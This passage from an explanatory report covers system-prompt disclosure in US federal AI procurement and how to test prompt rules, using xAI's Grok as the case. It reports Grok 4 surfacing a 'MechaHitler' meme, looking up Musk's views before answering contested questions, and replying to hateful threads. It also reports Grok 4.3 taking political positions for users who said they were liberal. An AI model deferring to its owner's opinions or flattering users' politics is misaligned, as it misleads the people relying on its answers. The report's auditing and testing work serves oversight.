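Even an exact copy of the prompt would leave out the model's training, any separate filters and much of what its tools do. On 15 July xAI explained two faults in its new model, Grok 4, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Grok had no surname, so when users asked for it, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked "What do you think?", it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Someone reading only the prompt could hardly have predicted either fault. xAI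 still tried to fix them by adding a line to the prompt that required "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

Outsiders can also look for changes in a model's answers. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tested a method of detecting ideological shifts, using Grok 4's published prompt and a copy that the researchers had edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long, realistic prompts, though this part of the study used only one edited prompt. An auditor could use such a method to detect an unannounced change, but not to determine whether the prompt, the model or something else caused it.

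### Disclosure in US procurement rules

The US government has made system prompts part of its rules for buying language models. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

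The order instructs the government to let vendors meet the transparency part of the second principle by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". The "or" means that a vendor could disclose evaluations, for example, instead of the system prompt.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued the detailed guidance that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets two levels of disclosure.

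| Level | What agencies request |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every purchase of a language model | Acceptable use policy; a summary "card" for the model, system or data; user guides; a way for users to report bad answers |
| Enhanced, if the agency decides it needs more | System prompts; content filters; results and methods of bias tests; changes made by a reseller, including its own system prompts |

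A vendor can therefore meet the minimum without showing anyone its system prompt. OMB lists system prompts under "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", even though a company can replace a prompt without training anything. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

The Grok lines show that a buyer may learn little from reading a prompt. A compliance officer would find no partisan judgment in "Reply to the post just like a human." The harm appeared only when the model replied to threads with hateful posts, so evaluations could have caught it only if they included such threads.

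*White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the guidance for relying on vendors' own evaluations and not requiring independent tests. The guidance also asks agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most major model developers already had such contracts. Hickok adds that users' complaints usually go to the vendor, which has an interest in how they are handled.

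A later contract clause emphasizes tests more. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, published a draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in early 2026. The draft reserved the government's right to run its own automated benchmarks on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which means testing the model together with its prompt, filters and tools. It mentioned system prompts by name only as material that the government itself might supply.

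The final version of GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a departure from its existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" was mostly removed. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" a model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively. "Configure" presumably covers the system prompt. The government kept its right to run automated tests and can suspend use of a model at any time.

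Contractors also have seven days to tell the government about a material change that increases bias or weakens safeguards. xAI's retired instructions were active for 16 hours, so under such a rule a buyer might learn of a similar fault only after it had ended. The government's own tests could catch the fault only if one ran during those hours.

### A specification that can be tested

A prompt would be much better evidence if each rule came with a test. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a model follows xAI's "independent analysis" line, but xAI's own description of the fault suggests that a program could count searches for Musk's opinions.

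| Requirement | Example for the "independent analysis" rule |
|---|---|
| A measurable behaviour | The share of replies to contested questions for which the log shows a search for the views of Musk or xAI |
| A pass mark, set in advance | Below 1% |
| A run without the rule | The same model, tools and questions, with only that line removed |
| Rewordings and formats | Several phrasings of each question and of the rule, with the rule as a sentence, as a list item and inside a tag |
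| A check for side effects | Accuracy on ordinary questions, and whether the model still looks up Musk's views when a user asks for them |
| A repeat | The whole test again after any change to the model, prompt or search tool |

Running the test without the rule shows whether the rule changes the model's behaviour. If Grok searched for Musk's views in 40 per cent of replies without the rule and 0.5 per cent with it, xAI could fairly credit the rule. If the figure were 0.5 per cent both times, the model would still pass, but there would be no evidence that the rule was the reason.

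Removing one line at a time can also mislead a tester. If two lines can each cause the same fault, removing only one leaves the fault in place, so the tester might conclude that neither line is responsible. Testing every combination of the three passages that xAI blamed would take 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the prompt.

OMB gives paired prompts as an example of a way to test political neutrality. A tester could ask for the best case for one party's tax plan, then for the other's, and compare refusals, length and factual errors. The way testers write the questions affects the result, though. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found that both GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3 tended to give more polarised answers to questions made by filling in a template than to questions written by a language model. A vendor that chooses its own questions could therefore make its model look more neutral, even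 unintentionally.

The number of trials a test needs depends on the failure rate it allows. By the 3/n rule, a limit of 1 per cent requires about 300 independent replies without a failure. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) quotes OpenAI's estimate that less than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. To support that figure, an outsider would need about 30,000 replies to the same mix of questions that users ask, without a failure.

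Repeating the test matters because a new model can behave differently under the same rules. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July with the same conversations about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the first test question. Grok 4.3 did so for 34 per cent of users who had presented themselves as strongly liberal. The audit couldn't establish whether xAI had intended the change, and Grok 3 was no longer available for further tests. Testers should keep the exact prompt, settings and full replies from every run, because they may not be able to run the old model again.
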